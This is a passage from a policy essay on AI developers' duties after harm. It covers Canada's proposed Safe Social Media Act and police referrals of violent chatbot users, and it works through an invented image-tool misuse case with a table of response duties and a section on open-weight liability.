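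The disputes continued through the autumn. British Columbia's attorney general asked the federal government to make AI companies accountable under criminal law (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge*, 2026). In October, OpenAI asked a court to review an order from the province's privacy commissioner to hand over documents (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

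The main federal response is Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which the Government of Canada (2026) introduced in June. A new Digital Safety Commission would have to publish guidelines on when chatbot companies should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but the bill would not oblige companies to do so. Companies would have to be open about their own thresholds. The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" of someone killing or seriously injuring another person. That is a much lower bar than the "imminent and credible risk" in OpenAI's old policy, because reasonable suspicion of a risk is enough. The bill expressly does not require companies to search for harmful content.

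Under the bill, if a user expresses an intention to commit suicide, self-harm or seriously hurt someone, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. In early December the bill was still in committee, with amendments expected in the new year, according to *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (howardalaw, 2026).

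The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy wanted Canada to regulate chatbots quickly but had doubts about compulsory police reports. Its paper *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* criticises OpenAI for never contacting the police about the account before the attack, but warns that mandatory reporting would make companies watch and disclose private conversations on a scale that fits poorly with Canada's constitutional rights. The Centre would rather see safer design, since it considers reporting a last resort that starts to work only when harm is already close.

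False alarms are the most predictable problem. Suppose, using invented figures, that a chatbot has ten million Canadian users, ten of whom are planning an attack. An automated screen catches eight of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of everyone else. The police would receive the names of eight people planning an attack and about 1,000 innocent people. If trained staff could first dismiss 95% of the innocent users without losing any of the eight, the police would receive 58 names, and about one in seven would belong to someone planning an attack. Real reviewers would make mistakes in both directions. A visit from armed officers harms a novelist or an angry teenager who was wrongly flagged, and it could be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis.

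A duty to report could also drive away people who need help. The best evidence is about therapists. After a 1976 California ruling, *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, many American states required therapists to act if a patient threatened someone. Edwards, in *Doing Their Duty* (2014), compared states over time and estimated that mandatory duties to warn raised homicides by about 5%, perhaps because some patients stopped confiding in therapists or therapists avoided risky patients. This is one study of a different relationship, and many chatbot users never read the rules that might deter them. But it is a good reason not to assume that more reporting would reduce deaths.

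A developer should have to tell the police only if a trained person has read the conversation and has reasonable grounds to believe that the user intends to kill or seriously injure someone else. This duty should apply even if the user has given no date or named no victim, since OpenAI's old threshold seems to have failed on that point. The developer should send only the relevant passages and publish how many referrals it makes. If the signs are weaker, or the user threatens only themselves, the chatbot should direct the user to human help, as Bill C-34 proposes. This rule would probably have covered the Tumbler Ridge account, since OpenAI has said it would refer the account today. Nobody can know whether a call to the police in June 2025 would have prevented the attack eight months later.

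### An image tool, hour by hour

An invented case shows what the six duties could achieve together. A developer runs an image tool on its own servers. Over six days, users make 4,000 sexualised pictures of real people and download 300 of the pictures. For simplicity, each picture shows a different adult, and users make about 28 an hour at a steady rate. The developer discovers the problem at the end of the sixth day.

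The developer cannot remove the 300 downloaded pictures. The other 3,700 are still only on its servers, so it can block access to them immediately, although a few users may have taken screenshots.

| Duty | First hour | First day | First month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop repetition | Switch off edits to photographs of people, which prevents about 28 pictures an hour | Test the block with reworded requests | Retrain the model, and restore the feature only if it passes new tests |
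| Preserve evidence | Save the model version, settings and logs | Move all 4,000 pictures to locked storage | Give investigators access and set a date for destruction |
| Find people | List the accounts that downloaded pictures | Identify 90 of the 300 people from names and links in users' requests | Let anyone check for pictures of themselves by submitting a photograph |
| Warn people | Nothing useful yet | Write to the 90 | Publish a notice for the other 210 |
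| Help remove copies | Calculate fingerprints of the 300 pictures | Send the fingerprints to platforms | Platforms block 160 of the 200 pictures that users try to post |
| Repair or compensate | Nothing yet | Open a helpline | Pay for searches and support, and begin to settle claims |

At the end of the month, 40 pictures are online because users had altered them too much for the fingerprints to match. Platforms have blocked 160, and the other 100 have not appeared on any participating platform. The developer has limited the spread of the pictures but has not recovered any, and every user who downloaded one may still have it, even if platforms blocked it. If the developer paid each of the 300 people $2,000 for practical costs, it would spend $600,000, and those whose pictures had spread could still sue for more.

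The developer should not write to the people in the other 3,700 pictures. It has already blocked those pictures, and telling people about them could cause distress without helping them protect themselves. But it should answer honestly if they ask, because some will want to know whether the user was someone they live or work with. The 300 are different because their pictures could appear at any time, and a person who knows this can warn an employer or ask the police for help.

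Faster detection would have achieved more than any of these measures. If the developer had switched off the feature at the end of the first day, users would have made about 3,300 fewer pictures and downloaded 250 fewer.

If the model is open-weight and the same users run it on their own computers, all 4,000 pictures are out of the developer's reach from the start. The developer has no logs to preserve, no list of accounts, and no pictures to fingerprint, and it may first hear of the problem from a victim. It can still keep its training and test records, publish a safer version, ask hosting sites to remove the old one, and help platforms recognise the model's pictures. Victims would have to find the copies and submit fingerprints themselves. Any claim against the developer would probably depend on whether releasing the model in that form was careless, because the developer could have done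 so little afterwards.

A company that downloads the open-weight model and offers it to the public as an online service can switch off the feature, search the logs and fingerprint the pictures. It should therefore owe the duties that depend on those abilities, even though it did not train the model. The original developer should have to tell the company about faults it discovers and supply a corrected version if it can. Similarly, in the warfarin case, if only the pharmacy chain has its customers' addresses, the chain should write to them, and the developer should have to give it the necessary information the same day.
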